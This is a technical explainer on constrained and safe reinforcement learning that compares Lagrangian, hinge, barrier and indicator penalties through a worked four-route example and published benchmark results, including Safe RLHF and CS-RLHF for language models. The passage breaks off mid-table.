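The formula for w comes from the shortest step back to the limit, which would have length g/‖∇g‖ if the cost surface were a flat slope. A steeper slope therefore needs a smaller step. Suppose the agent is 5 over the limit and α is 0.8. The extra penalty is 0.8 × 5/2² = 1 if the gradient has length 2, and 0.8 × 5/10² = 0.04 if it has length 10. The penalty vanishes once the agent is within the limit, so Belouadah and colleagues can prove that the modified problem has the same candidate solutions as the original.

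CSPO was compared with eleven other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, using a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The table gives some of the results, showing reward with cost in brackets. CPPOPID is the PID version of PPO-Lag.

| Task | PPO-Lag | CPPOPID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
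| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, and PPO-Lag on five. CSPO also got higher reward than PPO-Lag on every task except CarGoal, where PPO-Lag was over the limit. The margins were often small, and on HalfCheetah several other methods did much better. The PID version collapsed on the two navigation tasks here despite doing well on *HASARD*, which suggests its control settings don't transfer easily.

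CSPO has its own parameter to set, α. The reported results use 0.85 for the locomotion tasks and 0.3 for navigation, although the paper also gives a rule that ties α to the size of the violation. By design, recovery is slower where the cost surface is steep. On Humanoid, the agent took an average of 6.17 epochs to get back within the limit from steep regions and 2.33 from flat ones. Belouadah and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate cost gradients, which are hard to get when costs are rare.

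### Structural Dual Adaptation: solving for the price

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops the step-by-step update. It starts from the observation that, for a fixed policy, the opponent's best λ is zero if the policy's mean cost c is below d, and the largest value allowed if c is above d. The best λ jumps between these values even when the agent's cost estimate is exact. Small gradient steps smooth the jump but bring back the lag.

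Their method, SDLA, collects a batch of episodes, each with a total reward R and a total cost C, and then solves for the λ that minimises

τ log mean(e^((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

The last term makes large prices expensive, so the answer changes smoothly. The first term gives extra weight to episodes with a high reward after the charge, and τ sets how much extra. If m is the average cost with those weights, the solution is

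λ = β(c + m − d)

unless this falls below zero or above a cap. Since m itself depends on λ, the program finds the answer with a short numerical search, which takes about 1.5% more GPU time than PPO-Lag on Ant.

The cost now counts twice, once in c and once in m. If every episode has the same cost, the penalty weight rises above zero as soon as that cost passes d/2, so the penalty starts well before the agent reaches the limit.

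With a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lag was over the limit in 38.7% of training updates on Ant and 41.7% on Walker2d. SDLA reduced this to 6.7% and 13.0%. Its multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lag's, so a steadier multiplier can't explain the improvement. Part of the improvement comes from penalising cost before it reaches the limit. On Ant, a variant that starts penalising at the limit was over it in 52.9% of updates, compared with 24.8% for one that always starts at half the limit (d/2). On Swimmer, starting early made little difference (77.9% against 74.1%), while full SDLA reduced the figure to 27.1%.

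SDLA was the only method in the comparison to meet the mean cost limit in all 18 *HASARD* settings. In each setting, it also had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. In six settings, its reward was higher than that of human players, whose scores come from ten episodes. The baseline figures come from archived runs, so the comparison is less controlled than one using new runs. In some settings, SDLA's cost was well below the limit. On the first level of Volcanic Venture, for instance, it was 29.49 against a limit of 50.

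The drawback of dropping the running total is that SDLA's λ depends only on the current batch, whereas the ordinary rule keeps raising λ for as long as a violation lasts. Yu and colleagues show that SDLA reaches the exact constrained optimum if β matches a value that depends on the optimal multiplier, which is not known in advance. On the four routes that value is about 0.6. With their default of β = 0.1 (and τ = 1), λ would be about 1.1 for a robot following the best mixture, and D is the best route at that λ. Their experimental results were much less sensitive to β than this example. On Ant, costs stayed below 25 for every β they tried from 0.1 upwards.

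### The same multiplier in language models

Learned Lagrange multipliers are also used outside robotics, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a language model on scores from a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. Those people often have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in a single ranking, as when they compare a thorough answer with a refusal for a prompt that asks how to become a serial killer.

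In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and mark every response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels so that its output is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

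"Safe RLHF" starts from the requirement that every response have a cost of at most zero. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, it limits the average cost instead, and alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, the weight on cost. Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, this way for three rounds, and attacked it before the second and third rounds to find new failures. Human evaluators judged the resulting model more helpful and more harmless than the original. The method also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than training with a fixed λ.

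*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images. It updates the logarithm of λ, so λ stays positive without a cut-off at zero. It also divides the training objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the policy updates from growing with λ. At λ = 6, for example, reward gets a weight of 1/7 and cost 6/7.

A limit on the average has the same weakness here as for the robot, and harmless responses, with their negative costs, can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet the limit on the average, and replaces the constraint with one that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026)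 applies the trade-off while the model generates its response, without changing the model's weights.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to both the cost model and the multiplier. Ranking forces the cost model to score one of two harmless responses as worse, and with enough comparisons this can push a safe response over the boundary into unsafe. They also found that the cost model reacts to keywords. It scored advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the response mentioned picking a lock. Changing the multiplier can't correct such errors, because λ only weights whatever the cost model measures. They also note that the multiplier's guarantees hold for an average over the policies visited in training, as with the robot that alternates between C and A, but one can't sensibly average the weights of a large language model. They instead apply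 a fixed penalty to any cost above the limit.

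## Penalising only the excess over the limit

A linear penalty charges for all cost, including cost that the limit allows. At λ = 8 it ranks route A above route B, although both are within the limit and B earns three times as much. A hinge penalty charges only for the excess:

J_r − κ max(0, J_c − d)

Above the limit, each extra unit of cost lowers the objective by κ, as it would under a linear penalty with λ = κ. Below the limit, cost does not affect the objective, so the agent only maximises reward. Unlike with a fixed linear penalty, the threshold d affects the agent directly, because it sets the point where the penalty begins.

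### How large the weight must be

The hinge is an exact penalty, which means that a finite weight is enough to give the solution of the constrained problem itself. That weight is the optimal multiplier, λ*. When strong duality holds, every policy satisfies

J_r ≤ J* + λ*(J_c − d)

where J* is the best reward within the limit. Breaking the limit by one unit can therefore bring at most λ* of extra reward. If κ is larger than λ*, the penalty always outweighs the gain, and if they are equal, the agent at best breaks even.

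For the robot, J* is 68.9 and λ* is 55/9, or about 6.1. Always taking route C puts the mean cost 1 over the limit and earns a reward of 75, which is 6.1 more than J*. With κ = 4, route C is still worth 71 after the penalty, so it beats staying within the limit. With κ = 8 it is worth only 67, and the best choice is the mixture of A and C with a mean cost of exactly 10. The same mixture is best for every larger κ. The hinge penalty also determines how often the robot should take each route, which a linear penalty does not do even at exactly λ*.

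A quadratic penalty, κ max(0, J_c − d)², is smoother but not exact. Its slope is zero at the limit, so a tiny violation adds almost no penalty, while reward still rises at a rate of 6.1 per unit of cost. The robot's best mean cost is then 10 + 3.06/κ (for κ above about 3.1), which exceeds the limit by 0.31 at κ = 10 and by 0.03 at κ = 100. The excess approaches zero only as κ grows without bound.

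### Mean cost or the cost of each action

All this assumes that the hinge applies to the mean cost of the policy. Many algorithms score actions one at a time, and it is tempting to move the hinge inside:

score(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − κ max(0, Q_c(s, a) − d)

The four routes then score as follows.

| Action | κ = 2 | κ = 4 | κ = 8 | κ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
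| C | 73 | 71 | 67 | 59 |
| D | 80 | 40 | −40 | −200 |

Route C earns 15 more reward than route B but exceeds the limit by 1, so the robot switches to B only if the penalty weight κ is above 15. No linear penalty can select B. A weight of 8 is ample when the hinge applies to the mean, but here it leaves the robot on route C and over the limit.

When the hinge is inside the average, randomising no longer helps, because a mixture's score is the average of its routes' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them. The 8/9 mixture has no excess on average, but every trip along C is penalised for an excess of 1. At κ = 16 the mixture scores 54.7, less than B. The average of the excesses is at least as large as the excess of the average (Jensen's inequality), so for the same κ, applying the hinge to each action always gives a penalty at least as large as applying it to the average. Whether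 that is an advantage depends on whether low-cost trips should be allowed to offset high-cost ones.

### From P3O to SCARED

Zhang, Shen and colleagues brought the exact penalty to deep reinforcement learning in 2022 with Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), which adds a hinge on the estimated expected cost to the PPO objective. According to *P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024), the penalty weight in P3O must exceed the optimal multipliers. Nobody knows these in advance, so in practice the designer has to guess a large weight or raise it during training.

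SCARED raises it during training. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, designed SCARED for agents that keep adapting after training. Such an agent attempts a new task for many episodes in a row and improves by reading the record of its earlier attempts, while its network weights stay fixed. It can do damage while it is still learning the task, so Moeini and colleagues require the expected cost of every episode to stay within the limit, not just that of the final behaviour.

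This gives one constraint per episode. The standard approach would use one multiplier for each, but the designer would have to fix the number of episodes beforehand, and multipliers for late episodes get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. A single linear multiplier for all episodes penalises cost even in episodes that are already within the limit, and it lets episodes offset one another. For example, if three episodes have expected costs of 16, 9 and 4 and the limit is 10, their differences from the limit are +6, −1 and −6. These add up to −1, so the penalty term would slightly raise the agent's objective even though the first episode exceeds the limit.

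SCARED keeps the single multiplier but applies the hinge to each episode before adding up:

total expected return − λ Σₖ max(0, gₖ)

where gₖ is the expected cost of episode k minus the limit. In the example the sum is 6. The multiplier then follows the worst episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η maxₖ gₖ)

It rises by 6η here, and it can fall only when even the worst episode is below the limit.

Moeini and colleagues prove that the policy at every fixed point of this procedure is optimal among policies within the limits. A fixed point is a policy and a multiplier λ such that the policy maximises the penalised objective and the update leaves λ unchanged for any small η. They assume that expected return and cost are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, that an optimal policy within the limits exists, and that strong duality holds. If λ doesn't change, the worst episode can't be over the limit,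 so no episode is. The penalty is therefore zero, and since the policy maximises the penalised objective, no other policy within the limits can earn more.

Conversely, every optimal policy forms a fixed point with a multiplier equal to the largest of the optimal multipliers. If at least one limit is binding, any larger multiplier also gives a fixed point.

In the four-route example, suppose λ starts at 0 with η = 0.1, and the robot always finds the best policy for the current λ. λ climbs to 6.2, as it does with the linear penalty, which then begins to cycle between A and C. With the hinge, the best policy at that point is the 8/9 mixture. Its excess is zero, so λ stops changing, and anyone who stops training there gets the mixture itself.

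A real agent may not get there. Moeini and colleagues do not prove convergence, and their implementation differs from the theory because the agent can't observe expected costs. Instead, the program checks the total cost of each stored episode and adds λQ_c to the actor's loss only if that total was over the limit. The multiplier λ is also based on the worst recorded cost. If route B's expected cost of 9 came from one trip in ten with a cost of 90, those trips would still incur the penalty and keep raising λ. The program is therefore stricter than the problem it is meant to solve, which may be desirable if single accidents matter.

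The tests used three kinds of environment. In SafeDarkRoom, a 9 × 9 grid, the agent can see only its own position and has to find the goal and the obstacles by running into them. Goals and obstacles clustered near the centre during training and near the edges in the tests. SafeDarkMujoco is a version of this task with simulated robots. In SafeVelocity, robots have to run at target speeds that were not used in training.

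In all of them, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as its record of past episodes grew. It did better than an agent that imitates the learning histories of PPO-Lag, and better than two agents that update their weights during the test. With a larger budget, its return was higher. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget.

These rivals differ from SCARED in much more than the penalty, so their results are weak evidence about the hinge. A more informative comparison is on SafeDarkRoom, where a version with a separate multiplier for each episode was less stable and harder to tune.

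### A hinge for fixed datasets

A learned multiplier has a further drawback in offline reinforcement learning. Each update of λ requires an estimate of the current policy's cost, so the dataset must cover every policy that training passes through, including unsafe early ones that few people would deliberately collect data from. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that methods with a learned multiplier can't avoid this requirement. Their algorithm, WSAC, uses a hinge with a fixed weight, and its guarantees require the data to cover only one reference policy, such as the one that collected the data.

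WSAC applies the hinge to each action, and it measures the excess from the reference policy's cost instead of a fixed threshold:

Q_r(s, a) − λ max(0, Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, π_ref))

If the reference policy always takes route B, the excess is 2 for route C and 21 for route D, and the robot stays with B when λ is above 7.5. WSAC also uses pessimistic critics. Among the value functions that fit the data reasonably well, it picks the ones that make the new policy look worst compared with the reference policy.

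With exact value functions, the new policy gets at least as much reward as the one that collected the data, and any excess over the limit grows by at most 1/λ. With N records, limited data adds an error term proportional to 1/√N. However, the new policy's safety depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy always takes D, the hinge penalty for D is zero, and the robot keeps exceeding the limit.

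Wei and colleagues compared WSAC with six other methods on four tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit was 1. WSAC was the only method that stayed within the limit on all four, with costs between 0.27 and 0.67. On three tasks it also had the highest reward of any method within the limit, but only by 0.01 or 0.02. On the fourth, PointPush, plain imitation of the data also stayed within the limit and had a higher reward than WSAC, 0.13 against 0.07.

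### Penalties that start before the limit

A plain hinge penalty is zero until the agent's cost reaches the limit, so the agent keeps pursuing more reward until it crosses the limit. The penalty's slope then jumps from zero to its full value. Several methods smooth this corner so that the penalty starts to discourage cost before the agent reaches the limit.

P2BPO, the algorithm by Dey and colleagues, replaces the hinge with the softplus function:

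(1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

where x is the excess, negative below the limit. For large β this is almost a hinge. For smaller β, part of the penalty leaks through to the safe side, which is why they call the barrier permeable. At the limit itself the penalty is ln(2)/β, with half its full slope. With β = 1, route B, which is 1 below the limit, would get a penalty of 0.31, while route A, 8 below, would get almost none.

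Dey and colleagues prove that with m constraints and a penalty weight of 1, smoothing lowers the best achievable score by at most m ln(2)/β, which is 0.07 for one constraint and β = 10. The bound grows in proportion to the weight. It doesn't guarantee safety, because with a weight of 1, route D would still score about 100, the highest of the four. For safety, the algorithm relies on a weight that starts low and then follows the same update rule as a Lagrange multiplier.

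They trained each algorithm with three random seeds and a cost limit of 25, then tested it for 128 episodes. The table shows reward with cost in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lag | P3O | P2BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 983 (2.4) | 797 (10) | 992 (4.4) |
| Humanoid | 1,496 (0) | 2,562 (0) | 4,632 (0) |
| BallCircle | 675 (17) | 575 (22) | 728 (25) |
| CarCircle | 1,223 (22) | 527 (17) | 1,275 (25) |
| PointGoal | 15 (20) | 6.2 (28) | 12 (27) |
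| CarGoal | 14 (21) | 10 (19) | 15 (22) |
| PointButton | 4.2 (26) | 1.1 (17) | 3.8 (24) |
| CarButton | 0.7 (41) | −1.9 (23) | −0.2 (24) |

P3O stayed within the limit on seven of the eight tasks but often gave up a lot of reward. P2BPO beat it on all eight, and on seven tasks it had the highest reward of any of the nine methods that met the limit. Some of these wins don't mean much. Every method had a cost of 0 on Humanoid, so the large differences in reward there probably have little to do with how each method handles the limit. On CarButton, the best reward within the limit was below zero.

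On Humanoid, β = 10 worked best, and small changes to it made little difference. With β = 1, reward was low and the cost oscillated as it does with a learned multiplier, while with β = 100 the cost jittered around the limit, as it does with an ordinary penalty.

IP3O goes further and pays the agent a bonus for staying below the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty equal to the excess x above the limit and to

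α(e^(x/α) − 1)

below it. This is negative when x is negative, so subtracting it adds to the agent's score. The bonus grows quickly just below the limit and then levels off at α (times the penalty weight, η). If it kept growing, as it does with a linear penalty, the agent might give up on its task to collect it.

Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that any η at or above the optimal multiplier λ* gives the same solution as the constrained problem. The four routes are a counterexample. Just below the limit, the penalty's slope is still close to η, so if η is larger than λ* = 6.1, the robot gains more from the bonus than it loses in reward. It keeps reducing its cost until the slope falls to 6.1, at α ln(η/λ*) below the limit. With α = 1 and η = 8, the mean cost is 9.73 and the reward is 67.2 instead of 68.9. The error is on the safe side and is small when α is small, but IP3O lacks the exactness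 of the plain hinge.

In the experiments, α controlled how cautious the agent was. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 raised reward but led to frequent violations, while values above 0.5 barely improved safety. Hazra and colleagues used 0.5 for running robots, 0.1 for the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks and 1.0 for Bullet Safety Gymnasium. IP3O had the lowest total violations on the running robots and Bullet Safety Gymnasium, and came close to the best on navigation. These results partly reflect tuning, because α differed for each benchmark.

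A barrier penalty is steeper still near the limit. The classic version subtracts a multiple of −log(d − J_c), which becomes infinite at the limit and has no value beyond it. IPO, an earlier algorithm, uses such a barrier and therefore needs a starting policy that is already safe. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, get around this by switching to a straight line just before the limit. Writing g for J_c − d, their penalty is

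−(1/τ) log(−g) for g ≤ −1/τ², and τg + constant beyond that

The two pieces have the same slope, τ, where they meet, so the penalty works on either side of the limit. This algorithm is called PCPO, as is an older projection-based method.

With τ = 10, the robot settles at a mean cost of 9.98 and loses 0.1 of reward, or 1/τ. Yang and colleagues prove a matching bound of m/τ for m constraints, plus a term for an exploration bonus. But the slope never exceeds τ, so τ, like κ, has to be larger than the optimal multiplier. With τ = 5, the robot would always take route C.

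The exploration bonus applies near the limit and favours actions that strongly affect cost, to teach the agent where the boundary lies. However, the formula uses the absolute size of the effect, so an action that raises cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four running robots, using six random seeds, and set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. The table again shows reward with cost in brackets. TRPOLag uses a learned multiplier, and EPO uses an adaptive penalty on violations.

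| Task | Limit | TRPOLag | IPO | EPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,307 (259) | 1,096 (247) | 1,119 (218) | 1,342 (239) |
| Walker | 333 | 2,785 (295) | 3,138 (344) | 2,672 (318) | 3,572 (313) |
| Ant | 465 | 3,444 (467) | 3,966 (505) | 2,975 (442) | 3,752 (449) |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,303 (515) | 3,835 (476) | 2,680 (429) | 3,747 (432) |

Of the seven methods, only PCPO and EPO stayed within the limit on all four tasks, and PCPO earned 20% to 40% more reward than EPO. IPO earned slightly more than PCPO on Ant and HalfCheetah by breaking the limit. These results are good evidence for PCPO as a whole, but they don't show that a barrier is better than a hinge, because P3O was not in the comparison.

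### A fixed hinge for language models

CS-RLHF, which Pandit and colleagues propose in place of Safe RLHF, applies the same idea to language models. It maximises average reward minus a fixed λ times the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. Its cost model scores each response between 0 and 1, and scores below 0.5 count as safe.

Pandit and colleagues derive a rule for the weight that doesn't rely on exactness. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε receives a penalty of more than λε, which cancels all the reward it could have earned. The violation is therefore at most ε. The rule doesn't require knowing the optimal multiplier, but it can give a far larger weight than necessary. For the robot, keeping the violation below 1 would take a weight of 120, although any weight above 6.1 removes the violation entirely.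 In practice, Pandit and colleagues instead use a moderate weight that they found by experiment.

Because the hinge penalty applies to the average cost, harmless responses can still offset harmful ones, as in Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues considered penalising each response separately during training, but expected this to make the optimisation brittle. They instead do so after training, when the model answers a prompt. The model writes ten candidate responses, and the program picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a hinge penalty on that response's cost. With this step, over 90% of responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

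Human evaluators also compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the model into harmful answers. They judged CS-RLHF more harmless on 677 and Safe RLHF on 455, with 40 ties. On helpfulness, CS-RLHF won by 602 to 503. On 120 new trick prompts, 106 of CS-RLHF's answers were rated safe and 22 of Safe RLHF's, but these ratings came from CS-RLHF's own cost model. CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work. Since they found serious faults in the old cost model, the new one may well account for most of the gain.

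### The price of a large weight

In theory, any κ above the optimal multiplier works equally well, but Dey and colleagues argue against a very large κ because large weights magnify estimation errors. Hazra and colleagues attribute the low returns of P3O and IPO to the sharp change in gradient near the limit.

Both complaints stem from noise in the estimated cost. Whenever the estimate crosses the limit, the policy gradient changes by κ times the gradient of the cost. An agent that is working as intended has a cost right at the limit, so about half its batches of data will exceed the limit by chance. The resulting variance grows with κ², so doubling the weight quadruples it.

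Noise in the cost estimate also undermines exactness. Suppose the robot estimates its mean cost with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The hinge then applies only when the estimate is over the limit, so an extra unit of cost lowers the objective on average by κ times the probability of that happening. With κ = 7, which is enough without noise, the robot ends up always taking route C. Its mean cost settles exactly at the limit if κ is about 12.2. With κ = 50, its mean cost falls to about 8.8 and its reward to about 62. A large weight therefore makes an agent with noisy estimates cautious, even though the penalty is zero below the limit.

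Smoothing makes the jump gradual and reduces reward by a small, predictable amount. Another option is to start with a low weight and raise it only while the agent exceeds the limit, as P2BPO and SCARED do. This brings back an update rule with a step size to choose, but this is easier to get right than with a linear penalty because the weight only needs to end up high enough.

CS-RLHF has neither safeguard, and Pandit and colleagues' experiments show the consequences. When they let λ vary between 3 and 10, only about half of the responses to trick prompts were safe. With λ fixed at 30, every response was safe, but many safe and potentially useful answers became much less helpful. They had removed the adaptive multiplier because it was unstable, and they now suggest looking for a stable way to adapt λ.

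## Indicator penalties: cancelling the reward of unsafe actions

With a hinge on each action, the robot picks route B only if the weight is above 15, and a designer rarely knows such a number in advance. An indicator penalty has no weight to choose. It multiplies an action's reward value by 1 if the predicted cost is within the limit and by 0 if it isn't:

score(s, a) = 1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ d) × Q_r(s, a)

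With d = 10, route A scores 20, B scores 60, and C and D score 0, so the robot picks B. C exceeds the limit by 1 and D by 20, but both lose their entire reward, regardless of the size of the excess. As with the hinge on each action, randomising doesn't help, so the robot forgoes the extra 8.9 that the best mixture of A and C would earn.

### How CPQ works

Xu and colleagues built their offline algorithm, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), around this indicator. CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe instead of requiring the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour. They started from a more obvious design that imposed this requirement and also kept the mean of Q_c below the limit. The two requirements conflict when the dataset mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, because a policy that resembles the data copies its unsafe actions too. Discarding the unsafe records removes the conflict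 but also removes many of the high-reward records.

This begins with the cost critic, which minimises the average of

(Q_c(s, a) − y_c)² − α Q_c(s, a_ood)

The first term is the usual squared error for a recorded action. The second raises the predicted cost of out-of-distribution actions. To find these, CPQ samples several actions from the current policy and runs each through an encoder, a network trained to compress the recorded actions into codes that follow a standard normal distribution. An action counts as out-of-distribution if its code is too far from that distribution. The weight α grows until the average predicted cost of these actions reaches 1.5 times the limit, which would be 15 for the robot. In the earlier offline example, the dataset left out route D, and the critics wrongly predicted a reward of 130 and a cost of 8. CPQ would raise the predicted cost from 8 towards 15, so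 D would fail the test.

The reward critic then learns from a modified target:

y_r = r + γ E[ 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ d) × Q_r(s′, a′) ]

Suppose the step before the junction brings a reward of 5, γ is 1, and the policy takes B and C equally often. The ordinary target would be 5 + 67.5 = 72.5. CPQ's target is 5 + 30 = 35, because it counts C's reward as zero. If the policy always takes B, CPQ's target rises to 65. If C's reward were not set to zero, the critic's values for earlier actions would include reward that the agent can collect only by breaking the limit.

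Finally, the policy maximises the average of the same indicator times Q_r.

### Why CPQ doesn't subtract the cost

Xu and colleagues first trained the policy on Q_r − λQ_c with a learned multiplier, but it didn't work well. They blame the cost critic, which the extra loss term has "distorted". The term is designed to make the critic overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, but it also makes the critic overestimate the cost of familiar actions near the edge of the data.

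A linear penalty depends on the size of every prediction. If the spillover raises B's predicted cost from 9 to 9.8, B loses 3.2 points at λ = 4. The inflated predictions also raise the policy's estimated mean cost, which raises λ and increases the penalty on every action. The indicator depends only on which side of the limit a prediction falls. At 9.8, B keeps its full score of 60, and it makes no difference whether D's predicted cost is 15 or 150.

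But if the spillover takes B past 10, B loses its whole score. Something like this probably happened in the experiments, where CPQ's cost was sometimes below the limit. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the encoder misclassifying familiar actions as unfamiliar.

### What the theory covers

Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough α raises the predicted cost of every out-of-distribution action to at least the limit d. They analyse a critic that stores a separate value for each state and action. For this critic, each update adds (α/2) × ν/π_β to an action's predicted cost, where ν is the probability of sampling the action as out-of-distribution and π_β is its frequency in the data. They define an action as out-of-distribution if π_β/ν is at most some small number ε, so the update adds at least α/(2ε). Since costs are never negative, α = 2εd is enough. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10, α is 0.2.

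The theorem divides by π_β, so it applies to rare actions but not to absent ones like route D. In practice, absent actions are probably the easier case, because no recorded cost lowers their estimates.

A second theorem concerns the finished policy. It assumes that the squared errors of the ordinary and the modified Bellman updates stay below δ on the recorded data. After enough updates, the predicted cost is then within the limit in every recorded state, and the reward value differs from that of the best safe policy by at most

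4γ/(1 − γ)³ × ( √((1 − γ)/γ) + √(ε/g) ) × √δ

where g is the smallest discounted probability with which the recorded behaviour visits any state that the new policy visits. The bound grows without limit if the policy goes where the data hardly reach. It is also very loose. At γ = 0.99, it is at least 400,000 × √δ or so, which makes it a proof that the error vanishes with δ and little use as an estimate of the error. The promise about safety concerns the predicted cost, which may be wrong, and it can't hold in a state where every action fails the test.

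### CPQ's record

The original CPQ experiments used three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The cost was the torque on their joints, a stand-in for motor wear, with a limit of 30 on the discounted total. Each dataset had two million transitions, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods. CBPL diverged on all three robots. BEAR-Lagrangian had one multiplier for cost and one for closeness to the data, and the two kept rising in turn until the reward had little influence.

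CPQ's later results are much worse. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a collection of 38 datasets for navigation, running robots and simulated driving. The paper scales costs so that the limit is 1, and rewards so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns on record for the task. Hu and colleagues later reported CPQ's results on all 38 datasets. The table gives the published averages for CPQ; those from Liu and colleagues cover only some of the tasks.

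| Suite | Reward (Liu) | Cost (Liu) | Reward (Hu) | Cost (Hu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 0.36 | 3.15 | 0.24 | 3.45 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

CPQ far exceeds the cost limit on some tasks and earns very little reward on others. On CarButton2, where a simulated car has to press buttons without touching hazards, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. In Hu and colleagues' results, it met the limit on 27 of the 38 tasks, but these include all nine driving tasks, where its reward was below the lowest recorded reward.

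The two sets of results aren't fully independent. The figures for the four Button tasks are identical in both, although the two papers used different cost limits. The results can also differ greatly. On HopperVelocity, Hu and colleagues report a cost of 0 for CPQ, whereas Tao and colleagues report 15.31. Over the nine tasks in their comparison, CPQ's average reward was 0.16 and its average cost was 2.70.

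Liu and colleagues attribute both extremes to errors in the cost critic. The problem can't be specific to the indicator, because BCQ-Lag, which uses a learned multiplier, had an average cost of 2.88 on Safety Gymnasium. But CPQ does seem unusually fragile. Its safety depended noticeably on the amount of data. When Liu and colleagues relabelled some dangerous trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, CPQ's reward on the Safety Gymnasium tasks fell sharply and its cost rose.

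### Zero has to be the worst score

Now subtract 130 from every Q_r.

| Action | New Q_r | Q_c | Score with the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −110 | 2 | −110 |
| B | −70 | 9 | −70 |
| C | −55 | 11 | 0 |
| D | −10 | 30 | 0 |

Subtracting the same amount from every route's reward doesn't change the task. But routes whose reward is cancelled still score 0, which is now the highest score, so the rule selects the routes it should rule out.

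Xu and colleagues define rewards as lying between 0 and some maximum, and describe zero as a "pessimistic estimate" for unsafe actions. Zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, and many tasks give negative rewards, for example by subtracting a point for every step until the agent finishes. Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks give negative reward when the robot moves away from its goal, so negative values might account for some of CPQ's violations there, although the published results are not enough to tell.

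Normalising the critics can cause the same failure even when all rewards are positive. A and B are both below the mean, so PopArt normalisation makes their values negative, at about −1.4 and −0.24. An indicator applied to the normalised values would again rank C and D highest.

One remedy is to add a constant to every reward so that none is negative. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it favours longer ones. If a robot loses a point for every step until it delivers its parcel, adding a point per step cancels the penalty for delay.

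### How negative is negative enough

The other remedy is to give unsafe actions a large negative value instead of zero. In the shifted example, any value below −70 makes B the best route again. In general, this value must be lower than the value of any permitted action, which can be as low as r_min/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the lowest reward forever.

This assumes that the agent can recognise an unsafe action when it takes one, which Q_c is supposed to make possible. Often a designer can only list the unsafe states, such as a collision, and the agent receives the penalty some time after the action that made the collision unavoidable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how large the penalty must be in this case. Their model is deterministic, and an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives the penalty at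 every step. They also count a state as unsafe if a violation has become inevitable, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. Their main assumption is that the violation then happens within H steps, whatever the agent does.

An unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps, followed by the penalty forever. Its value is therefore at most

( r_max(1 − γ^H) − penalty × γ^H ) / (1 − γ)

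A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe forever, so it is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). For the safe action to win, the first quantity must be smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

penalty > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The table shows this minimum penalty per step at γ = 0.99.

| Steps to violation, H | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 1 |
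|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
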